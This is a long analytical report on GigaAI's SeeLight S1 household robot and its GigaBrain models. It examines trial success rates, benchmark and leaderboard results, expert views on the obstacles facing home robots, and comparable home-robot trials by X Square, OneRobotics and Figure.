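GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded in 85% of its trials. The smallest number of trials that can give 85% is 20, so it most likely succeeded 17 times and failed three times. If the other models also had 20 trials each, π0.5 would have succeeded ten times, GigaBrain-0.1 eight times, Xiaomi's model six times and G0.5 four times.

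Seventeen successes in 20 tries give only a rough estimate of the robot's true success rate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard Wilson method, is 64% to 95%. If a chore has twelve steps, like the Wuhan breakfast, and the robot gets one try at each, an 85% overall success rate means that each step succeeds about 98.7% of the time. π0.5's 50% overall rate would mean 94.4% per step.

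At GigaBrain-0.7's 85% success rate, a family that heated food once a day would see about one failure a week, and only 32% of weeks would pass without one (0.85⁷). How much this matters depends on the failure. A robot that can't find the microwave handle wastes a few minutes, while one that drops a hot dish makes a mess and may hurt somebody. GigaAI has not described the three failures.

GigaAI has not published the menu or how long the chore took, and it is unclear whether the trials used the same microwave as the demonstrations. If they did, 85% is the success rate in a familiar kitchen. The scoring rule also doesn't mention human help. A trial in which somebody straightened the dish should count as a failure, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

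### Chores the robot had not practised

A robot delivered to a new home may have to work without this practice. Ye, Sun and colleagues therefore also tested GigaBrain-0.7 straight after its general training, on long chores it had not specifically practised.

On the H01, the model had an average success rate of 58.3% on three chores with objects and layouts like those in its general training data: folding crumpled clothes, tidying a couch and throwing away rubbish. It averaged 13.3% on three less familiar chores (another clothes-folding task, sorting items and heating something in a microwave) and succeeded no more than 30% of the time on any of them. The PiPER's average fell less, from 63.3% to 26.7%.

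The microwave result matters most for the family trial. The H01 heated food successfully 85% of the time after practice, but at most 30% of the time without it. The two tasks may differ in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole gap. A new home might also be easier than GigaAI's unfamiliar tests. Ye, Sun and colleagues found that the model performed worst when the objects, the room and the combination of actions all changed together, whereas a family's microwave may be the only new thing in the chore. Still, these results suggest that GigaAI would have to train the S1 further for many homes, or at least for many kinds of appliance.

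The paper also includes some encouraging examples. The H01 picked out grapes and moved them as instructed, although its own training recordings contained no grapes and it had never seen the test scene. Both robots folded crumpled garments that were not in their recordings. These are single runs that GigaAI chose to show, and some of the knowledge may have come from other robots' recordings, which could have included grapes.

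In simulation, GigaBrain-0.7 performs well when a scene's appearance changes. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, it succeeded 66.8% of the time in clean scenes and 67.9% when the simulator varied the surroundings, while π0.5 fell from 70.7% to 46%. Both models scored lower on EBench, whose simulated tasks include moving around and longer chores. GigaBrain-0.7 scored 33.3% and π0.5 scored 28.1%. A change of lighting or wallpaper may therefore affect an S1's performance much less than a new sequence of actions.

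### Choosing the right spoon

GigaAI also tested whether the H01 would act on the object it was asked for. The six short tasks included picking up a spoon of a given colour and picking up the fork to the left of a plate. Moving the wrong object counted as a failure. All the models had trained on the tasks beforehand.

GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 84.2%, compared with 75.2% for π0.5. It scored 100% on pressing the right button, picking the right bowl and choosing a wooden block by its position, but it picked the right spoon only 56.3% of the time. It did worse than π0.5 at picking out the requested piece of tableware, with 61.1% against 66.7%.

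It is hard to tell from these figures whether the robot misunderstood the request or fumbled the grasp. The spoon, for example, may be hard to grasp because it is thin and lies flat on the table. On the PiPER, GigaBrain-0.7 got the right spoon every time, so a weak understanding of colour words is unlikely to be the main problem.

### What happens without System 3

System 3, the world model in GigaBrain-0.7, gives the robot's controller a picture of the next goal and a label for progress. To test whether these signals help, Ye, Sun and colleagues trained versions with neither, one or both. The score in the table includes credit for partly completed tasks, while success counts only fully completed ones.

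| Test | Neither | Picture only | Progress only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes on the PiPER: success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score | 68.3% | 81.7% | 85% | 88.3% |
| Average time | 107 s | 83 s | 79 s | 75 s |
| Wrapping a gift on the PiPER-X: success | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Score | 61.1% | 71.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Average time | No success to time | 65 s | 60 s | 55 s |
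| Sorting cubes on the H01: success | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

The PiPER-X is a version of the PiPER. The strongest evidence for System 3 comes from gift wrapping. Without System 3, the robot's score put it more than halfway through the task, but it never finished. With both signals, it finished four times out of five. The robot already folded clothes successfully every time without System 3, and adding it made the robot about 30% faster.

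The evidence from the H01 is weaker. Its success rate rose from 40% to 55% with System 3, which is three extra successes if each version had 20 trials, the fewest that can give exactly 55%. With that many trials, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about four times in ten if System 3 made no difference. The average score rose much more, from 55% to 87.5%, so System 3 probably helped the H01 get further through the task.

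These are also the only real-robot tests in the paper with completion times. A minute or two for folding is quick for a robot, although Ye, Sun and colleagues don't say how many garments each trial included. They give no times for heating food or washing dishes, so even a 100% success rate on the dishes would not show whether the robot was fast enough for most families.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

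The GigaBrain-0.5M* paper of February 2026 covers more household tasks, on other companies' robots. Wang, Li and colleagues first tested GigaBrain-0.5, the base model for GigaBrain-0.5M*, on eight tasks after training it separately for each. Six resemble tasks that Ye, Wang and colleagues used for GigaBrain-0 in 2025.

Some of these tests used the AgiBot G1, a wheeled humanoid closer in form to the S1 than the PiPER is. The G1 prepared juice successfully in every trial, up from 90% with GigaBrain-0, and collected laundry successfully in more than 80% of trials, 10 points higher than with π0.5.

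GigaAI then used PiPER arms to compare ways of learning from trial runs on three tasks: folding laundry, packing a box and making espresso. Its method, RAMP, gives the robot's controller an estimate of progress and a prediction of upcoming images. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, uses a progress signal but no predicted images. GigaAI built its own version of RECAP on GigaBrain-0.5, so the comparison isolates the effect of the predictions fairly well, but it doesn't show how GigaBrain-0.5M* would perform against Physical Intelligence's own robot.

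The paper's summary reports a gain over RECAP of "approximately 30%" on challenging tasks including all three. The results section specifies percentage points and gives the figure only for packing a box and making espresso. If RECAP succeeded 70% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points would bring success to 100%, while a relative gain of 30% would bring it to 91%. RAMP's success rates were nearly perfect, so RECAP's were probably around 70% on those two tasks. Laundry folding had less room to improve, because GigaBrain-0.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time before this extra training.

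Wang, Li and colleagues don't give the number of trials in their text, so "nearly perfect" is hard to interpret. It could mean one failure in ten or one in a hundred, and someone who makes coffee every morning would notice the difference.

RAMP's results also depend on human corrections during the trial runs. Such corrections helped GigaBrain-0.7, whose average success across three assembly tasks and packing a gift box was 30% after demonstrations alone and 57.5% after learning from stored trial runs. It reached 100% on all four tasks after a further round with live corrections.

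That is a remarkable improvement, but it may be based on only a few trials. If each final score comes from ten trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. GigaAI has not published how many corrections each task took, so it is unclear how many the same improvement would require in a hundred different kitchens.

### RoboChallenge

RoboChallenge is a benchmark in which outside organisers test many companies' models on the same real robots. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Most of the paper's authors work for the robotics company Dexmal, and the rest for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The first set of tests, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a fixed table, including folding a dishcloth, watering a plant, turning on a tap and making a vegetarian sandwich.

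An entrant trains a model on the organisers' demonstrations, up to 1,000 per task, and runs it on its own computers. The model receives images from the robot's cameras over the internet and sends back movement commands. A tester sets out the objects and the robot tries each task ten times, for 300 runs in total.

The robot can also earn up to ten points for progress in each run. For opening a drawer, it gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving the arm back. It loses half a point for each retry. The run counts as a success even if the arm doesn't move back, since that stage is not essential.

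The organisers found that testers can strongly affect the results. People who had built a model gradually learned where the robot did best and placed a box in those spots, though the positions looked random. Testers now see a reference photograph laid over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match. GigaAI's published rules for its own tests describe no such control, so some of its results could depend on where testers placed the objects.

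Wang, Li and colleagues report that an intermediate model, GigaBrain-0.1, ranked first on Table30 on 9 February 2026. It succeeded in 155 of 300 runs (51.67%), while π0.5 succeeded in 128 (42.67%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

GigaBrain-0.1 has since lost first place. 王 (2026), in *揭秘具身智能的榜单生意链*, counts four changes of leader in half a year. By 16 November the best success rate had reached nearly 70%, according to 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026). GigaBrain's exact rank in December is unclear. The GigaBrain-0.7 paper reports no RoboChallenge result, so the newer model may never have entered.

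GigaBrain-0.1 led the benchmark in February but was not reliable at chores. In GigaAI's later tests on the H01, it heated food successfully only 40% of the time after practice.

GigaAI had also trained its entry for the particular tasks in the benchmark. RoboChallenge has a harder "generalist" track, in which one model must handle many tasks, as a home robot would. In the organisers' first results, π0.5 succeeded 42.67% of the time when trained separately for each task but only 17.67% as a generalist, partly because the generalist version trained on far fewer demonstrations. Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a generalist success rate of 45% for its model and 37% for a rival, DM0.

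### How far to trust a leaderboard

Because entrants run their own models, RoboChallenge can't check which model is controlling the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that an entrant could substitute another model or have a person help, and ask entrants to publish their models so that others can repeat the results. There is no evidence that GigaAI substituted another model or had a person help.

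GigaAI has a connection with the benchmark. Its *GigaBrain Challenge 2026* (2026), the page for a workshop and competition, lists a RoboChallenge track on real robots. The shared competition gives both the company and the benchmark some publicity, but that doesn't make the February score wrong.

Robot companies have strong reasons to seek first place on leaderboards. 王 counts more than 20 active leaderboards and names GigaAI among the companies that advertise their wins. The article's main example is another company, 千寻智能, which announced first place on a different leaderboard, RoboArena, the same day it announced 1.5 billion yuan of new funding. Outsiders then noticed that two accounts had supplied 72% of the scores. RoboArena investigated and removed suspicious data, and the company's model disappeared from the main ranking. RoboChallenge uses its own testers, which protects it from this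 particular problem.

GigaAI has published its base model, so outsiders can now run some tests. The page for *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base* shows 4,339 downloads in a month. The download appears to leave out System 3, so testing it might understate what the full system can do.

A model can also perform worse when other teams use it. In November 2026, 15 teams in Shanghai had 48 hours to get the same published model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, working on the same type of robot. Their tasks were picking up fruit and vegetables, putting cosmetics in a clear box and sweeping rubbish off a table. 智东西 reports that the organisers' 647 recordings lacked some of the objects, such as star fruit, so teams had to record their own demonstrations. One team added more than a hundred and still failed to beat its first-round result, because the new recordings didn't match the test closely enough. GigaAI could have the same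 problem if it sends engineers to record chores in a family's kitchen.

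## What experts say home robots still lack

GigaAI's laboratory results suggest that the Maker H01's main weakness is that it does chores it has practised far better than ones it hasn't. Outside experts mostly expect the same problem in homes. None of the experts cited below appears to have tested a SeeLight S1, and several say that home robots lack whatever their own laboratory or company works on. They may still be right, but the points they agree on deserve more weight than any one expert's opinion.

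房, 龙 and colleagues (2026) interviewed four of the experts for Science and Technology Daily in *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*. Chan (2026) quotes Samm Sacks in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*. The other remarks appeared in Shen and Du, tech360.tv and 人民日报海外版.

| Speaker | Reported in 2026 | Position and interest | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing | May | Founder of Unitree, which sells humanoids | Homes are still too difficult |
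| Guo Renjie | May | Founder of the robot maker Zeroth | Changing homes, size, weight, scarce data |
| Samm Sacks | June | Fellow at New America, a think tank | Cost, fragility |
| Li Yonglu | June | Shanghai Jiao Tong University; builds reasoning systems for robots | Judgment, understanding, reasoning |
| Chen Yingying | July | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation | Generalization |
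| Chen Yihao | July | Tsinghua University; heads a center that collects training data and develops touch sensors | Scarce data, lack of touch |
| Sun Tao | July | Tianjin University; designs lighter, muscle-like drives | Heavy, stiff machines |
| Wu Yiming | July | Founder of 仝人智能, which has a rival approach to robot software | Understanding |
| Liu Shaoshan | November | Heads the embodied-AI center at a Shenzhen research institute | Reliability over time |

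### Moravec's paradox

Li Yonglu used Moravec's paradox to explain why housework is hard for robots. The paradox is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Li said Go and mathematics can be easier for machines than grasping objects or folding clothes. Fortune China's *专家称机器人仍难完成简单的人类动作* (2025) reports that Hans Moravec and other computer scientists noticed in the 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but could not do what a small child can. A lecturer quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Robots can go all the way to Mars* complains that robots can get to Mars but can't pick up the groceries.

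At a conference in December 2025, Deepak Pathak, chief executive of Skild AI, gave one explanation of why household tasks are harder for robots than acrobatics. He showed a video of a robot bounding along a pavement and pointed out that it touched nothing but the ground. A person picking up a bottle keeps correcting the movement by eye, usually without noticing. Handling laundry can also vary more than doing a backflip, because a shirt comes out of the dryer crumpled differently each time.

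Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's chief scientist, made an argument similar to that of Shen and Du. He said dancing and flips mainly use a robot's "cerebellum", while chores depend on its "brain", which has to understand the surroundings, plan, act and keep learning. This distinction favors GigaAI, whose robot does chores and doesn't dance, but it is consistent with what Li and Pathak say.

Chores need fine control of movement as well as understanding. Zhu's colleague Ye Yun gave 房 and colleagues the example of passing someone a glass of water. The robot has to judge how hard to grip, move smoothly if the glass is full, and let go only when the other person has hold of it. The robot's body also matters a lot, since GigaBrain-0.7 sorted cubes far better on the PiPER arms than on the H01.

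Li also thinks robots are weak at judgment, understanding and reasoning, which is close to Zhu's point about the brain. His team is working on this gap and, according to his web page, is building a "reasoning-driven system" for machines that act in the physical world.

Li was most likely talking about home robots in general, although his remarks appear in an article about the S1. He doesn't mention the S1 in any of the quoted remarks, and in one he refers to "still-developing household robots" in the plural. Global Times took the comment on Moravec's paradox from the magazine Vista, without giving the title or date of the Vista article.

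### Speed and the four books

Shen and Du also list three much-quoted failures. A robot took more than five minutes to tidy four books, often took more than ten to fold one garment, and sometimes spilled water when reaching for a mug. Their source is "some media reports" about people who had tried robot housekeeping services, and they do not name the robot. It was very probably not the S1, since GigaAI is not known to have offered such a service.

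The most likely candidate is the robot that X Square and 58.com send to customers' homes with a human cleaner. Yicai Global's *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* reports that the robot took about six minutes to arrange four books and seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened. Both accounts probably describe the same machine, and perhaps the same visit, because the number of books and the time match closely.

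The story about the garment is harder to trace. AFP watched X Square's Quanta X1 Pro fold a pair of trousers in "several minutes", which may not mean ten. The Belt and Road News Network reported that an X Square robot took more than ten minutes, but that was to pick up a towel during its first test in a home. Somebody retelling the story may have confused the two, or another customer may have timed a robot folding a shirt more slowly. The source of the claim about spilled water is unknown.

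Official accounts of the same service can sound quite different. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes the robot stacking books from a sofa, returning them to the bookcase and then changing jobs "in a single, fluid operation", but gives no times. X Square is a Shenzhen company, so the city government had a reason to leave out the pauses.

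Home robots from companies other than X Square can also be slow. At a 2026 appliance show, Ecovacs's household robot Bajie tidied shoes slowly and needed repeated prompts, according to KrASIA's *Appliance makers place the future of home robots on display*. The S1 was also slow to make a breakfast of bread and chicken wings, which took just under eight minutes, but this was much less slow than taking six minutes for four books.

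For laundry, at least, reliability is a bigger problem than speed. At ten minutes a garment, a load of 20 takes three hours and 20 minutes, well within the S1's eight-hour battery life. If nobody has to watch the robot, a family that comes home to folded laundry might not care how long it took. But if the robot gets stuck on the third garment while they are out, they come home to 18 unfolded ones.

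### Coping with a home that keeps changing

Liu Shaoshan told 人民日报海外版 that the main challenge for a home robot is finishing its tasks continuously, safely and reliably while the home changes around it, and recovering when something goes wrong, rather than performing any single action. The newspaper's reporter saw an example of this difficulty at an exhibition in Wuzhen in November, where a robot dog could not demonstrate its skill at finding lost objects because the crowd got in the way.

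Chen Yingying considers weak generalization the biggest technical obstacle to robots in homes. For example, a robot that sees a half-full glass at the edge of a table has to recognise the glass and also infer that it is fragile, contains liquid and could fall if lightly knocked. Guo Renjie points out that homes follow no standard and keep changing. Wang Xingxing sees great potential in the home but calls it challenging at this stage. His caution is telling because he would gain from making the market sound closer. His company, Unitree, shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Chan.

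GigaAI acknowledges the problem. Ye told 房 and colleagues that homes have no fixed layout, tasks or habits, and that the answer is a model that adapts to each home without separate programming. Liu agrees that nobody can train a separate system for every household. The disagreement is over how close the S1 is to such a model. Ye says it already adapts to different homes, but the H01's poor results on chores it hadn't practised support the critics.

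Figure AI reported in September that its robot completed about 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes where it had not trained. Liu took this as a sign of better generalization, but said the result still needed independent verification and the robot was clearly not reliable enough to sell.

### More data or better understanding?

The experts disagree about how to close this gap. Wu Yiming thinks the industry relies too heavily on the idea that a bigger model trained on more recordings will eventually work in any home. He told 房 and colleagues that a robot with a real understanding of cups would recognise a new one without having seen ten thousand others, and could still tell your cup from mine. His company instead tries to represent space and physical laws with a single mathematical method.

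Ye also says that robots must understand the physical world, but expects them to learn this from data. GigaAI uses its world model to combine internet video, recordings of people, simulations and recordings of robots. He said one of the company's models performed as well with about a tenth of the experimental data as with the full amount, though the article doesn't describe the test.

Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, partly supports both views. He says that models built mainly around language represent three-dimensional space, physical causes and actions inefficiently, and that the field still lacks a model that can reason and plan with them. GigaAI's world models are one attempt to build such a model. For now Ye has the stronger case, because models trained on large amounts of data have measured success rates on chores, while 房 and colleagues report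 none for Wu Yiming's method.

That data is still scarce. Chen Yihao estimates that collecting enough for a general home robot might take more than a hundred years at the traditional pace, though he doesn't specify how many robots would share the work. Recordings of touch and force are especially rare, and a camera can't show how firmly somebody is holding an egg. His center therefore has people do housework in light, wearable sensors, with no robot present. It expects to collect 600,000 hours of recordings in 2026, about 16 times the movement data behind GigaBrain-0.7, and 1.5 million in 2027. Software will still have to translate these recordings of human hands into movements a gripper can make.

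Guo Renjie also says home data is scarcer than industrial data, but that the situation is improving. Eric Guo, who runs another company, AI² Robotics, told Chan that collecting varied enough data from public and private places could take years.

### Safety and privacy

Sun Tao, who worries about the robots' mechanics, told Fang and colleagues that most humanoid arms use stiff position control instead of compliant control. If poor light throws the robot's vision off by a few centimetres, the arm may hit something else with a force of tens of kilograms. A robot weighing 40 to 45 kilograms could also hurt somebody by falling over, however good its software. In a US court filing in November 2025, Figure AI's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleged that a malfunctioning Figure robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel fridge door.

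The S1's compliant control and wheeled base reasonably address Sun's concerns, though GigaAI has published no tests of the compliant control. Neither feature addresses Chen Yihao's warning that a large robot following a preset path may not notice a person or pet approaching from behind or from the side. His center is developing a skin of pressure sensors that stops the robot at a touch, and ultrasonic sensors, similar to a car's parking sensors, that slow it before contact. GigaAI has not said whether the S1 has anything similar. Ye said that handing robots to ordinary families safely takes long testing in real settings, and that the company should approach it with "reverence" (敬畏).

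To protect privacy, Chen Yingying recommends that the robot do its computing on board, without an internet connection, so that no data leaves the home. Liu would also keep as much processing as possible on the robot, collect only the data a task requires, and protect it with encryption and access controls. This advice conflicts with GigaAI's plan to improve its models with recordings from homes. GigaAI could let each family choose whether to share recordings, but it would have less training data as more families declined.

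A commentary in 人民日报海外版 warns that old people and children may become emotionally dependent on a robot with a human-like voice and face. It says companies should make clear that the robot is a machine, obtain consent from relatives or guardians, and keep an off switch and a way for a person to take over. It also raises the question of who is responsible if a robot fails to report an old person's fall, which matters for people like the 75-year-old couple who wrote to GigaAI.

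### Cost

Sacks told Chan that humanoids are expensive to make, break easily and need highly structured surroundings. The Mercator Institute for China Studies finds that Chinese models are cheaper than foreign ones but still "far too expensive for widespread deployment". Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from $46,000 in 2025 to about $21,000 by 2050. GigaAI's hope of getting the S1's hardware cost below $14,700 by June 2027 looks very ambitious beside that forecast. The comparison is loose, because the bank's average covers many kinds of humanoid and some Chinese models already cost less than $6,000.

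A low price wouldn't help if the robot did too little. The 人民日报海外版 commentary quotes an internet user who thought a humanoid costing more than 10,000 yuan was less practical at home than a 3,000-yuan robot vacuum cleaner.

China Youth Daily's *未来家务大都靠机器人？* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,333 young people, 53.1% of those who had used smart household devices wanted them to handle more complex chores, while only 25.3% wanted lower prices. This suggests that many care more about usefulness than price, but they were thinking of dishwashers and robot vacuum cleaners and might answer differently about a machine that costs as much as a car. One respondent worried that more complex devices would cost more to repair.

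Yang Ning, a Beijing content creator who tried a robot cleaning service, told Chan that watching the robot sort shoes was "amazing", but she found it rather inefficient and too big to move around easily in a small home.

### Should unfinished robots go into homes?

Zhu argues for doing so because laboratories are controlled, while real households are messy, unpredictable and always changing. A robot that has worked only in a laboratory will not have encountered most of the problems it would face in a family's home.

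Wang Qian, X Square's chief executive, makes the same argument in *Chinese Robot Startup Tackles Complexities of Household Chores*. Customers mainly complained that his robot was slow and clumsy, and he admitted that it sometimes put slippers in the kitchen or stopped to "think" halfway through wiping a table. He said it could improve at simple tasks only by entering real homes. The Belt and Road News Network reported that the robot that had needed ten minutes to pick up a towel could wipe a table by itself a week later. That is encouraging, but the account comes from the company's side, and wiping a table is a different task from picking up a towel.

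Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua assistant professor who founded a robot company, goes further and says the disorder of homes makes them the best place to develop general intelligence. All three men run or help run companies that need data from homes, so they have a commercial reason to want robots there early.

Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of 墨奇智能, told a forum in Wuzhen that robots should develop their abilities elsewhere before moving into homes. He would start with hotels and serviced apartments, where robots can practise often and send the data back. 芝诺机器人, whose robots make beds in pairs, is starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities for similar reasons. A hotel has hundreds of beds to make and staff nearby to help, but testing robots there can't show how they would cope with a toddler at home.

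GigaAI's staff-housing phase is a compromise between these positions. 房 and colleagues report that the S1 began tests at 光谷之寓 on 31 May. A photograph supplied by GigaAI identifies the site as apartments for skilled workers (人才公寓), which largely confirms that it is the staff housing. Their article, published on 2 July, also says the robots would enter residents' homes in batches from the third quarter. If so, the June tests may have taken place mostly in unoccupied flats, which is further reason to doubt that 100 robots were already working in occupied homes. Starting in empty flats would also have been cautious, since an S1 could drop a dish without hurting a resident.

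### When might ordinary families have one?

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Zheng, GigaAI | May | Major advances in home-robot sales and AI models | By 2028 |
| Shang Dengke, GigaAI | June | Housework robots entering ordinary homes | 2029 to 2031 |
| Huang Quanzhou, Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | June | Humanoids more common in high-end communities and care homes | 2027 to 2029 |
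| Huang Quanzhou | June | Humanoids increasingly entering ordinary homes | "Over the next five years and beyond" |
| Industry view in 人民日报海外版 | November | Robots that patrol, fetch things, tidy simply or give old people non-medical help | 2029 to 2031 |

Shang, the S1's project manager, seems more optimistic than Huang, but the difference may be small. Huang's "over the next five years and beyond", as China Daily reports it, could mean that robots will start to reach ordinary homes after five years or that they will do so gradually from now on. If he meant the second, his forecast overlaps with Shang's. Both men also have an interest in how soon people expect home robots to arrive.

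Huang's order makes economic sense, because wealthy households can pay before mass production lowers the price. Care homes can share one robot among many residents and have staff who can step in when it fails, but many residents are so frail that a small knock could injure them. Sacks thinks there is "a long way to go" before people would be comfortable with humanoids caring for the elderly or children. Robots that carry laundry and meals around a care home could arrive much sooner than robots that help residents out of bed.

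The November forecast is the easiest to believe because the robot it describes would do the least. A robot that fetches a parcel or checks that the windows are shut can be useful even if it cannot cook. The forecast is not evidence that a robot able to do all the chores on the S1's list would be ready in the same period.

Forecasts can also be too cautious. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how the roboticist Benjie Holson set chores for humanoids, from opening a door to buttoning and hanging up a shirt, when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the test within months. But completing a chore for a test is much easier than doing it every week. In October 2026, Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* found no robot system that could reliably do the laundry from start to finish.

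## Other robots tested in homes in 2025 and 2026

When GigaAI launched the SeeLight S1 in May 2026 as China's first general-purpose home robot, another two-armed robot on wheels had already been tidying flats in Shenzhen for two months. Other companies were also testing robots in homes or preparing to, so whether the Wuhan trial was first depends on what counts as a home robot and whether the home must be occupied.

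### A robot that comes with a cleaner

X Square and 58.com started their joint cleaning service in Shenzhen in March 2026 and later extended it to Beijing. A customer books a three-hour clean, and a professional cleaner arrives with X Square's robot, the Quanta X1 Pro. It is 1.6 metres tall, with a wheeled base, two long arms and claws for hands, so it has much the same build as the S1.

X Square Robot (2026) announced the launch on 18 March as "China's first home-cleaning robot service". Two days later, an article from the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission called the machine the nation's first home cleaning robot. That can't be literally true, because robot vacuum cleaners already dominated the household market. The company's claim about the service is easier to defend.

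The cleaner does deep disinfection and the work that needs judgment. The robot wipes tables, picks up small rubbish, and tidies shoes and toys. In one Shenzhen home it also cleaned the cat litter box and helped the cleaner fold a duvet. In the Beijing flat that AFP visited, the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees while the robot folded clothes. She said the robot had "reduced the workload a bit".

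The Shenzhen article lists sweeping among the robot's jobs, but Yicai Global booked a visit in May and reported that the robot could not sweep, mop or clean hard-to-reach corners. Yicai's account is more reliable because the outlet ordered the service as an ordinary customer would.

In March a visit cost 74 yuan, about half the price of a clean without the robot. By late May the price had doubled to 148 or 149 yuan, about the same as an ordinary cleaner on the platform. According to 梁, the 149 yuan pays for a complete clean by the human. Customers therefore pay nothing extra for the robot or the engineer who comes with it, and the two companies presumably lose money on each visit. The bookings show that people will let such a robot into their homes, but not what they would pay for its work.

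It is unclear how many homes the robot has visited. AFP reported in June that around 200 households had booked since March. In late May, an X Square safety supervisor told Yicai that the service had received more than 400 orders since launching "last month", probably meaning the Beijing launch. That figure may include customers who were still waiting, since in March one Shenzhen resident found no free slot for nearly two weeks. Even 200 homes would be twice the number of S1 robots in GigaAI's first batch.

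The robot spent little total time in those homes. At three hours each, 200 visits make 600 hours and 400 visits make 1,200. A hundred robots that stayed in people's flats and worked two hours a day would reach 600 hours in three days. If GigaAI's trial ran as planned, it would soon produce more hours of housework, but X Square's robot would have worked in a greater variety of homes.

### How well the visits went

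There is no known success rate for these visits, and customers' accounts are mixed. 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) reports that the robot often needed minutes to plan a simple movement when tidying a desk, that it could not find the shoe cabinet, and that a job that takes the cleaner one minute could take the robot half an hour. The robot was also slow to handle four books on Yicai's visit. Tan Pei, who booked a visit to her Beijing flat out of curiosity, told AFP that the robot wasn't perfect but had folded a pair of trousers "quite well".

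The supervisor told Yicai that most customers were interested in robots, and mentioned content creators who wanted to film one and parents who wanted their children to see one. These customers may be more patient than a family that just wants a clean flat.

Users also complained about noise, according to *机器人进家庭* (温, 2026). Gan Ruyi (甘如饴), the X Square partner in charge of algorithms, agreed that both speed and noise could be improved, and said real users don't live by a script.

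In April, X Square's chief executive, Wang Qian, had predicted that the robots entering homes in May should in theory manage any job within their physical reach, with remote staff as a backup (赵, 2026, *对话自变量CEO王潜*). The robot that Yicai booked fell well short of this. It may have been an older model, because X Square had promised the new one for about 26 May, two days before Yicai's article appeared.

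Wang insisted that this was a paid service open to anyone, not an experiment. Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* describes it as a test to gather data. It is probably both, since customers get a clean flat and X Square gets recordings from real homes that it could not have replicated.

X Square has given more detail than GigaAI about how it protects privacy. Its robot stays off unless the customer agrees, its software masks images before they leave the machine, and the company promises not to share data with third parties. A customer who refuses the robot still gets their home cleaned, but a family that refused GigaAI's robot would have to leave its free trial.

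### Who is controlling it?

X Square's chief operating officer, Yang Qian, contrasts the company's robot with machines that depend on scripts or remote control, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention* (2026). But Wang said that when the robot can't do something, it signals a remote operator, who takes over to get it past the difficulty and then returns control to the AI. He compared this with Baidu's driverless taxis.

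Wang also said in April that the robot hardly needed staff on site. But an X Square engineer helped the robot into the flat AFP visited, and a safety supervisor came with the robot Yicai booked. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that such robots still need people who can trigger an emergency stop, and that the industry has no widely recognised safety standards. Yicai reported that a poor network connection could make the robot's movements shaky, which suggests that at least part of its control depends on remote computers.

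Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher quoted by Shenzhen Daily, likes the pairing of robots and people because it lets autonomy grow from 70% to 90% and then 99%. This matters a lot for the cost of remote help. If autonomy is the share of working time in which a robot needs no help, and no two robots need help at once, then

robots per operator = 1 / (1 − autonomy)

One operator could look after about three robots at 70%, ten at 90% and 100 at 99%. At 99%, one person could in theory support all of GigaAI's first batch. In practice, several robots would sometimes get stuck at once, perhaps when many families wanted breakfast, so GigaAI would need more operators.

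### Training flats and paid data collection

In Beijing's Haidian District, robots practise housework in two flats originally meant for skilled workers. Beijing Municipal Government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026) reports that the AI Genesis Community, a cluster of AI companies and research institutes, turned the flats into places to collect training data. Trainers teach the robots to wash cups, prepare meals, make beds and clean rooms. Nobody appears to live in the flats with the robots.

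A flat like this has real rooms, and a trainer can have the robot make the same bed fifty times a day without disturbing a resident. But it lacks the unplanned changes that residents make, such as leaving wet towels on the bed or moving the cups overnight. If the flats at 光谷之寓 in Wuhan were empty in June, that stage of the S1's trial was more like the Haidian project than like X Square's visits.

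Under OneRobotics' 45-million-yuan data contract, the company's OneRo H1 robots will put away, tidy and fetch things in kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms and on balconies. tech360.tv does not name the customer or say whether anyone lives in these homes. The contract is worth more than twice as much as the hardware for 100 S1 robots, which would cost 20 million yuan at the implied current price.

In August OneRobotics also signed a framework agreement with 58.com, X Square's partner. Gasgoo's *OneRobotics, 58.com Reach Deep Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two companies plan to share real-world data, deploy robots and "explore" how to collect recordings of daily life. 58.com serves more than 45 million families, so it can give robot makers access to far more homes than they could easily find themselves. The agreement does not show that OneRobotics had already sent robots to any of these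 families.

### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

Figure AI, a Californian company, has published more detailed results from homes than any of the Chinese projects above. On 17 September 2026 it reported that its two-legged humanoid, Figure 03, had succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's chief executive wrote that Figure had rented the homes (Adcock, 2026). They probably had no residents during the tests.

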